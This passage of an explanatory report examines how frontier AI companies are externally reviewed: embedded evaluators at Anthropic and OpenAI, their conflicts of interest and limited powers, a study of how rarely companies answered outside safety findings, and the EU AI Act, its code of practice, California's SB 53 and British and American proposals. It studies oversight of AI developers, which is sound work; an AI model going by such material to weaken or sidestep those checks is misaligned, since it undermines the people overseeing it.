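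Evaluators who work inside a company can also form personal ties with its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go to staff drinks and then find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them.

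Anthropic's policy bans personal ties for formal outside reviewers, and extending that ban to embedded evaluators could remove some of the existing conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Neither approach prevents new friendships, so the evaluators' organization might also rotate its embedded staff and have colleagues outside the company check their conclusions. The drawback of rotation is that each new person must learn how the company works.

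METR has published several disagreements with Anthropic, which counts against the harshest version of the objection. But it has mostly agreed that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen how it would handle a finding that threatened a major release.

Gyges also traces a recent $10 million grant to METR, which came through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, had funded the programme. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. The free tokens are a simpler problem, because METR gets millions of dollars' worth and would notice if they stopped.

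METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't need cash from any AI company. It could also publish the value of the tokens it gets from each one. Another evaluator, FAR.AI, sets a stricter limit in *We are committed to transparency*, capping its income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual revenue.

The size of the team is a more practical worry. Gyges says METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs expertise matching every role in development. Six people can't provide that, but they can test a few important claims thoroughly. The three-week visits show that this can work. They shouldn't then let Anthropic present the result as an assessment of the whole company. Access doesn't make up for missing skills either. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees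 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stresses expertise and repeatable tests.

Gyges' remaining objection is that Anthropic can remove METR. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state, and the bank can't remove them. The comparison is misleading on this point. Still, Gyges goes too far in calling it a malicious lie, because Amodei may have meant only that both groups work on site.

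A company would attract a lot of bad publicity if it expelled its evaluators after promising them access, but much less if it declined one request for data or offered narrower terms the following year. Transluce has a good defence against this gradual loss of access because it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, though these rights don't let either evaluator force a company to cooperate.

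### Whether companies act on the findings

No embedded evaluator at either company has the power to stop a release. Reviewers in other industries often lack that power too, but a regulator or a separate approver may act on their objections. At an AI company, the executives who receive the objections usually also decide whether to release the model. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the board's safety committee, but the dispute process doesn't let it block a model.

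*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined what AI companies had done about earlier outside findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse results that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety policies, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk.

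The researchers then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

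Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as having no response. A company that fixed a fault without announcing it would count as not having responded, and outsiders couldn't tell that it had fixed anything. It might have kept quiet to avoid drawing attackers to older versions. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its pilot report, which improved the company's safety argument without necessarily changing the model or its safeguards, so that correction alone might not count as a response either.

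Casper and his colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and verifying the fixes, as in the food, drug and transport industries. Embedded evaluators are well placed to verify fixes because they can inspect the changed system without waiting for the company to describe it. They would have to stay until the fixes are made, or come back afterwards. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January, probably before OpenAI has had time to fix much of what Transluce finds.

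## What the law requires: the EU AI Act, its code of practice and California's SB 53

Embedded evaluators need an AI company's permission to work, and they can't make the company act on what they find. The European Union's AI Act gives reviewers the right to see the evidence and the power to keep a product off the market, but only for a small group of systems. The Act's code of practice for the most capable models calls for outside evaluation but allows exceptions. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

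### What a provider must write down

The AI Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are used for listed purposes, such as hiring, policing and supplying electricity. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name.

The Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance with its requirements, but it doesn't specifically require a safety case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the documentation rule when it amended the Act in July. The requirements cover subjects including risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Unlike a safety case, the documentation follows a list that legislators wrote in advance. The article on risk management comes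 closest to a safety case because it requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though it doesn't set an acceptable level. A provider could include a safety case in the documentation, but an assessor couldn't reject the documentation for lacking one.

The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for building and maintaining the product. Under the European Commission's *Article 17*, this must include an "accountability framework" setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The framework has to cover testing, data labelling, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, among other tasks. A RACI matrix with these tasks as rows would probably be enough. The mention of labelling is useful because nobody clearly owned that task in the braking network example. But the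 article doesn't limit a task to one accountable person or require checkers to be separate from authors. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, describes a draft European standard, prEN 18286, that would add some detail, such as making top management responsible for the compliance strategy.

### Self-assessment or a notified body

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The type of system determines whether the provider does this itself or needs a notified body, a third-party assessor designated by an EU country, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments.

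| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying people from their faces | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards and chooses to assess the system itself |
| Other uses on the list, such as hiring, policing and electricity supply | The provider |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

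The standards in the first row are "harmonised standards", which the EU has recognised as a way to meet the Act's requirements. The Commission can also issue its own "common specifications" to fill gaps.

Under this arrangement, how independent the assessor must be depends on what the system is used for and very little on how much harm it could do. The provider of a safety component for an electricity grid may assess its own work, while a system that recognises faces in old television footage may need an outside assessor. IEC 61508 would do nearly the opposite, because a grid failure could kill many people. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of reviewers is therefore a legal reason not to extend it.

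### A hiring tool

The European Commission's *Employment* page lists software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates as high-risk, because recruitment systems may perpetuate historical discrimination. The EU AI Act exempts some listed systems that have little influence on decisions. But the Commission explains, in an example about matching candidates with vacancies, that a system can't use this exemption if its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

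Because hiring is not a biometric use, the provider assesses the tool itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that it designed and developed the tool as documented. It then declares that the tool conforms to the Act.

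The procedure doesn't specify who inside the company does the checking, so the engineer who wrote the documentation could also approve it. Even I0, the lowest grade of independence in ISO 26262, requires a second person to do the check if it takes place. A provider that wanted a more credible self-assessment could follow I3 and assign the check to someone outside the department that built the tool.

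The ranking software may also run on a language model from another company. The 2026 amendments require the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply, and breaking this duty can now lead to a fine. Carmakers and their suppliers have similar agreements, but theirs come from an industry standard and a contract.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If the supplier replaces the language model a year later and the rankings change, the provider probably has to assess the tool again. Changes in a system that keeps learning after sale are exempt if the provider described them in advance in the technical documentation.

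For example, the tool might adjust itself every month to recruiters' choices. The provider could state in the documentation that women's share of the top-ranked candidates will stay within two percentage points of its level in the original tests. Monthly changes inside that limit would need no new assessment. But the provider both sets the limit and decides whether the tool has crossed it. Zhao's automated gate has the same weakness when developers control the threshold.

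### Face recognition in a television archive

A second company sells software that finds politicians in a public broadcaster's archive by comparing the footage with reference pictures. The European Commission gives this as an example of remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. According to the list in Statewatch's *Annex I*, the category excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a passport gate that compares a traveller with their own photograph would not count.

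A company that has applied only part of the relevant standard must use a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the technical documentation and the quality management system, and continues to monitor the latter afterwards. It can see the data sets, demand more tests, and run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. If it finds, for example, that the software often confuses women in black-and-white footage, it can refuse the certificate, which the company needs to sell the system legally.

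These rights are much stronger than those METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's documents. But the same company could avoid the notified body by applying the whole standard, and it would decide for itself whether it had done so, though an authority might check later. How many biometric systems get an outside assessment will therefore depend on how soon the standards are ready.

### Who may be a notified body

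Under the European Commission's *Article 31*, a notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors, and of other operators with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI, or do other work that might conflict with their judgement, particularly consultancy. A firm that had helped a provider prepare its documentation therefore couldn't certify the result. A subsidiary of the provider couldn't either, though it might count as an "independent organisation" under IEC 61508.

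The provider of a biometric system may choose any qualified notified body, unless the police or the immigration authorities will use the system, in which case a public authority does the assessment. A notified body that refuses many certificates could lose customers to a more lenient one, as a strict audit firm could in Gujarat.

In 2026, the European Union changed who chooses the assessor for some AI systems. This applies to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly.

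The amendments do not include Gujarat's fixed prices and random assignment, or anything like the experiment's backchecks. The change will also affect few systems, most of them biometric, because the Act lets providers assess nearly all their other covered systems themselves.

The Act is more specific about competence than IEC 61508. A notified body must always have enough staff who know the relevant types of AI and data, and the 2026 amendments add a list of codes for the kinds of AI each body can assess. One code covers systems that process images and video, another covers generative AI, and a third covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. If the countries that designate the bodies check each body's expertise properly, these rules should prevent an expert on tabular data from certifying a face recognition system.

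### Dates, and systems already on sale

The AI Act's main duties for providers of high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but were postponed because the standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Notified bodies that already assess those products may assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Product-specific laws now mostly govern machinery, as they do cars and aircraft.

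A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the hiring company makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from redoing old paperwork, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and delay improvements that might count as significant changes.

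### The code of practice for general-purpose models

A language model that can do many things isn't a high-risk system in itself. The Act has separate rules for such "general-purpose" models, and stricter ones for the most capable, which could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk"). A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet those rules. The European Union notes in the 2026 amendments that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code has a good argument that it is obeying the law, but the Commission can still disagree.

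The code's nearest equivalent to a safety case is the Model Report. In it, the company describes the model, its risk assessment and its safeguards, then explains in detail why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable and how much safety margin there is. The company also has to state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, which is what Barrett and colleagues wanted from Google DeepMind. In the example of the AI assistant, the company might write that its argument fails if a new tool raises the model's score above the biologists' red line.

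The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days, but must send an interim version first. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, so the company still approves its own report.

A company must update its report when something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, such as an incident, further training or a new use. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, although the code allows exceptions, for example when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

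The code also commits companies to allocate responsibility for systemic risk at every level, and describes an arrangement that it will normally accept.

| Responsibility | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, such as its risk or audit committee |
| Ownership of the risk | The executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or product development |
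| Assurance | The head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate |

Unlike the AI Act's accountability framework, this arrangement separates the people who create the risk from the person who monitors it. The separation is only managerial, since both may report to the same chief executive. The company must also give these people enough money, staff and access to information, support that the Nimrod's safety manager and many NHS safety officers lacked.

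Qualified independent evaluators must test the model as well, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The company also doesn't need them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. In both cases, it must use the Model Report to justify not having an outside evaluator.

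Both exceptions make sense. Retesting every minor update would waste scarce experts' time, and a strict rule would be impossible to obey if no experts were free. But the company makes the first judgement on whether a model is similarly safe, just as Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold that triggers outside review. The second exception could also reward a company for offering evaluators poor terms. If it advertises for evaluators but offers them only two weeks and no access to internal records, the best ones may decline. The AI Office should ask to see the terms of the offer as well as proof that the company advertised.

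By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code of practice, along with about twenty smaller companies. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments described here. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments add powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. During an inspection, AI Office officials may enter the company's premises in the EU and examine its records. They may also ask staff for explanations, more freely than OpenAI's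 embedded assessors can.

### California's SB 53

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Lawfare. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). This led to SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

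SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to do so. Before deploying a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. The statute limits this second duty to large developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* can be read as extending it to smaller frontier developers.

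The developer still decides whether to hire an evaluator, which one, what it may see and what happens to its findings. Suppose the company with the AI assistant reports that "an outside laboratory tested the model for biological risks". That could be true even if the laboratory reported to the head of model development and never saw the worst red-team results. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would need to know what the laboratory did not see before it could call the statement misleading.

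*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, warns that without a firm requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. On this reading, California's law relies on trusting developers and leaves out much of the verification. The paper quotes the report in which the experts write that "transparency alone is insufficient" and use the tobacco industry as their example of companies distorting what the public knows.

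Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in a field that changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. But the report says that California needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and must make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. Officials probably could not check many of the companies' claims before that ecosystem exists, because the law mostly gives the state documents to read.

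The report treats early choices, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, as likely to shape the system for years. One useful choice would be to ask for the terms of each outside evaluation: who chose and paid the evaluator, what access it had, and whether it could publish. A company that had picked an evaluator unlikely to criticize it would then have to admit that or lie. METR already includes most of this information in its reviews.

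California is also working on a system to help businesses find third-party AI assessors. An expert told CIO Dive that this was a first step towards a market in which more audits are required or expected.

### Britain's gaps and America's proposed standards body

Britain's government has an AI Security Institute with the expertise to test frontier models, but no law makes companies cooperate with it. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements and recommends action on each. The third gap is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Others are the lack of legal powers to access models, evidence of safety before release, and power to halt a deployment.

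These gaps are connected. An institute with a legal right to verify a claim still needs access to the model to do so, and if it finds the claim false, it can only publish its opinion unless someone has the power to act. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government's assessment differs from the company's. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. That would take the final decision on acceptable risk away from the developer's chief executive, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's code does before a release. Britain has limited power over developers, though, because companies based in the United States and China make most of the leading models.

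In the United States, companies promised in the White House Accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and several proposals would go further. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models.

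A standards body could assign reviewers and apply one set of rules to every member, which no company can do alone. Its independence would depend on who appointed its leaders and controlled its budget. If the companies did both, the body would be a shared internal review department. Musk's rivals would have plenty of expertise, but a company would gain from exaggerating any fault it found in a competitor's model, and two companies that tested each other could agree to be lenient.

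### Whether outside review should be compulsory

Voluntary review depends on a company's goodwill. Anthropic let METR review its claims about automated research, but a company that expected unfavorable findings could have refused. A legal duty to allow review would bind that company too. It would also be fairer to careful companies, which now bear costs and delays that their competitors can avoid.

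The shortage of reviewers that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes is a serious problem. If a law required a full review of every model next year, companies would have to buy reviews from people who couldn't do them well. Guaranteed demand would lead more people to train as reviewers, but that would take years. Legislators could start by requiring review of a few very important claims, such as a company's conclusion that its model is below a danger threshold, and extend the requirement as the field grows.

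Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At an assumed $50,000 per person-month, that is $200,000, or 0.04% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. Reviews that include new tests and internal records would cost several times more and still be affordable. Delay matters more to these companies, because a month's wait can let a rival launch first. For a small firm that sells hiring software, the fee could be a burden, which is a decent argument for letting such firms assess themselves if someone checks a sample of their work.

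Compulsory review can also give companies more reason to influence the reviewers. Conflicts of interest can arise even without bad intentions, because the field is small and people move between every side of it. According to the Carnegie report's disclosures, one of its writers now works at Anthropic and another at the California Office of Emergency Services, which has a role in carrying out SB 53. A third works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. There is no sign that these moves affected the report, and disclosing them was right. Excluding everyone who has worked or will work in the industry would leave very few reviewers, so limits on current financial ties and a waiting period before changing sides are more realistic.

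The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that required reviews may look at the wrong things. A badly designed review system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, required tests of a frontier company's released model could miss the danger from a more capable model that only its staff used.

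This is a good argument against a badly written duty, and the Center itself favours outside assessment. Miranda Bogen, who directs its AI Governance Lab, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to outsiders who need to know, compulsory repairs, and a clear division of responsibilities. The compulsory repairs look most urgent, because the Belfer Center rarely found a documented response to outside warnings. The AI Act's notified bodies already have a simple version of this power. If they refuse a certificate to a provider that needs one, the provider can't sell its system until it fixes the faults that led to the refusal, but frontier models themselves don't need a certificate.
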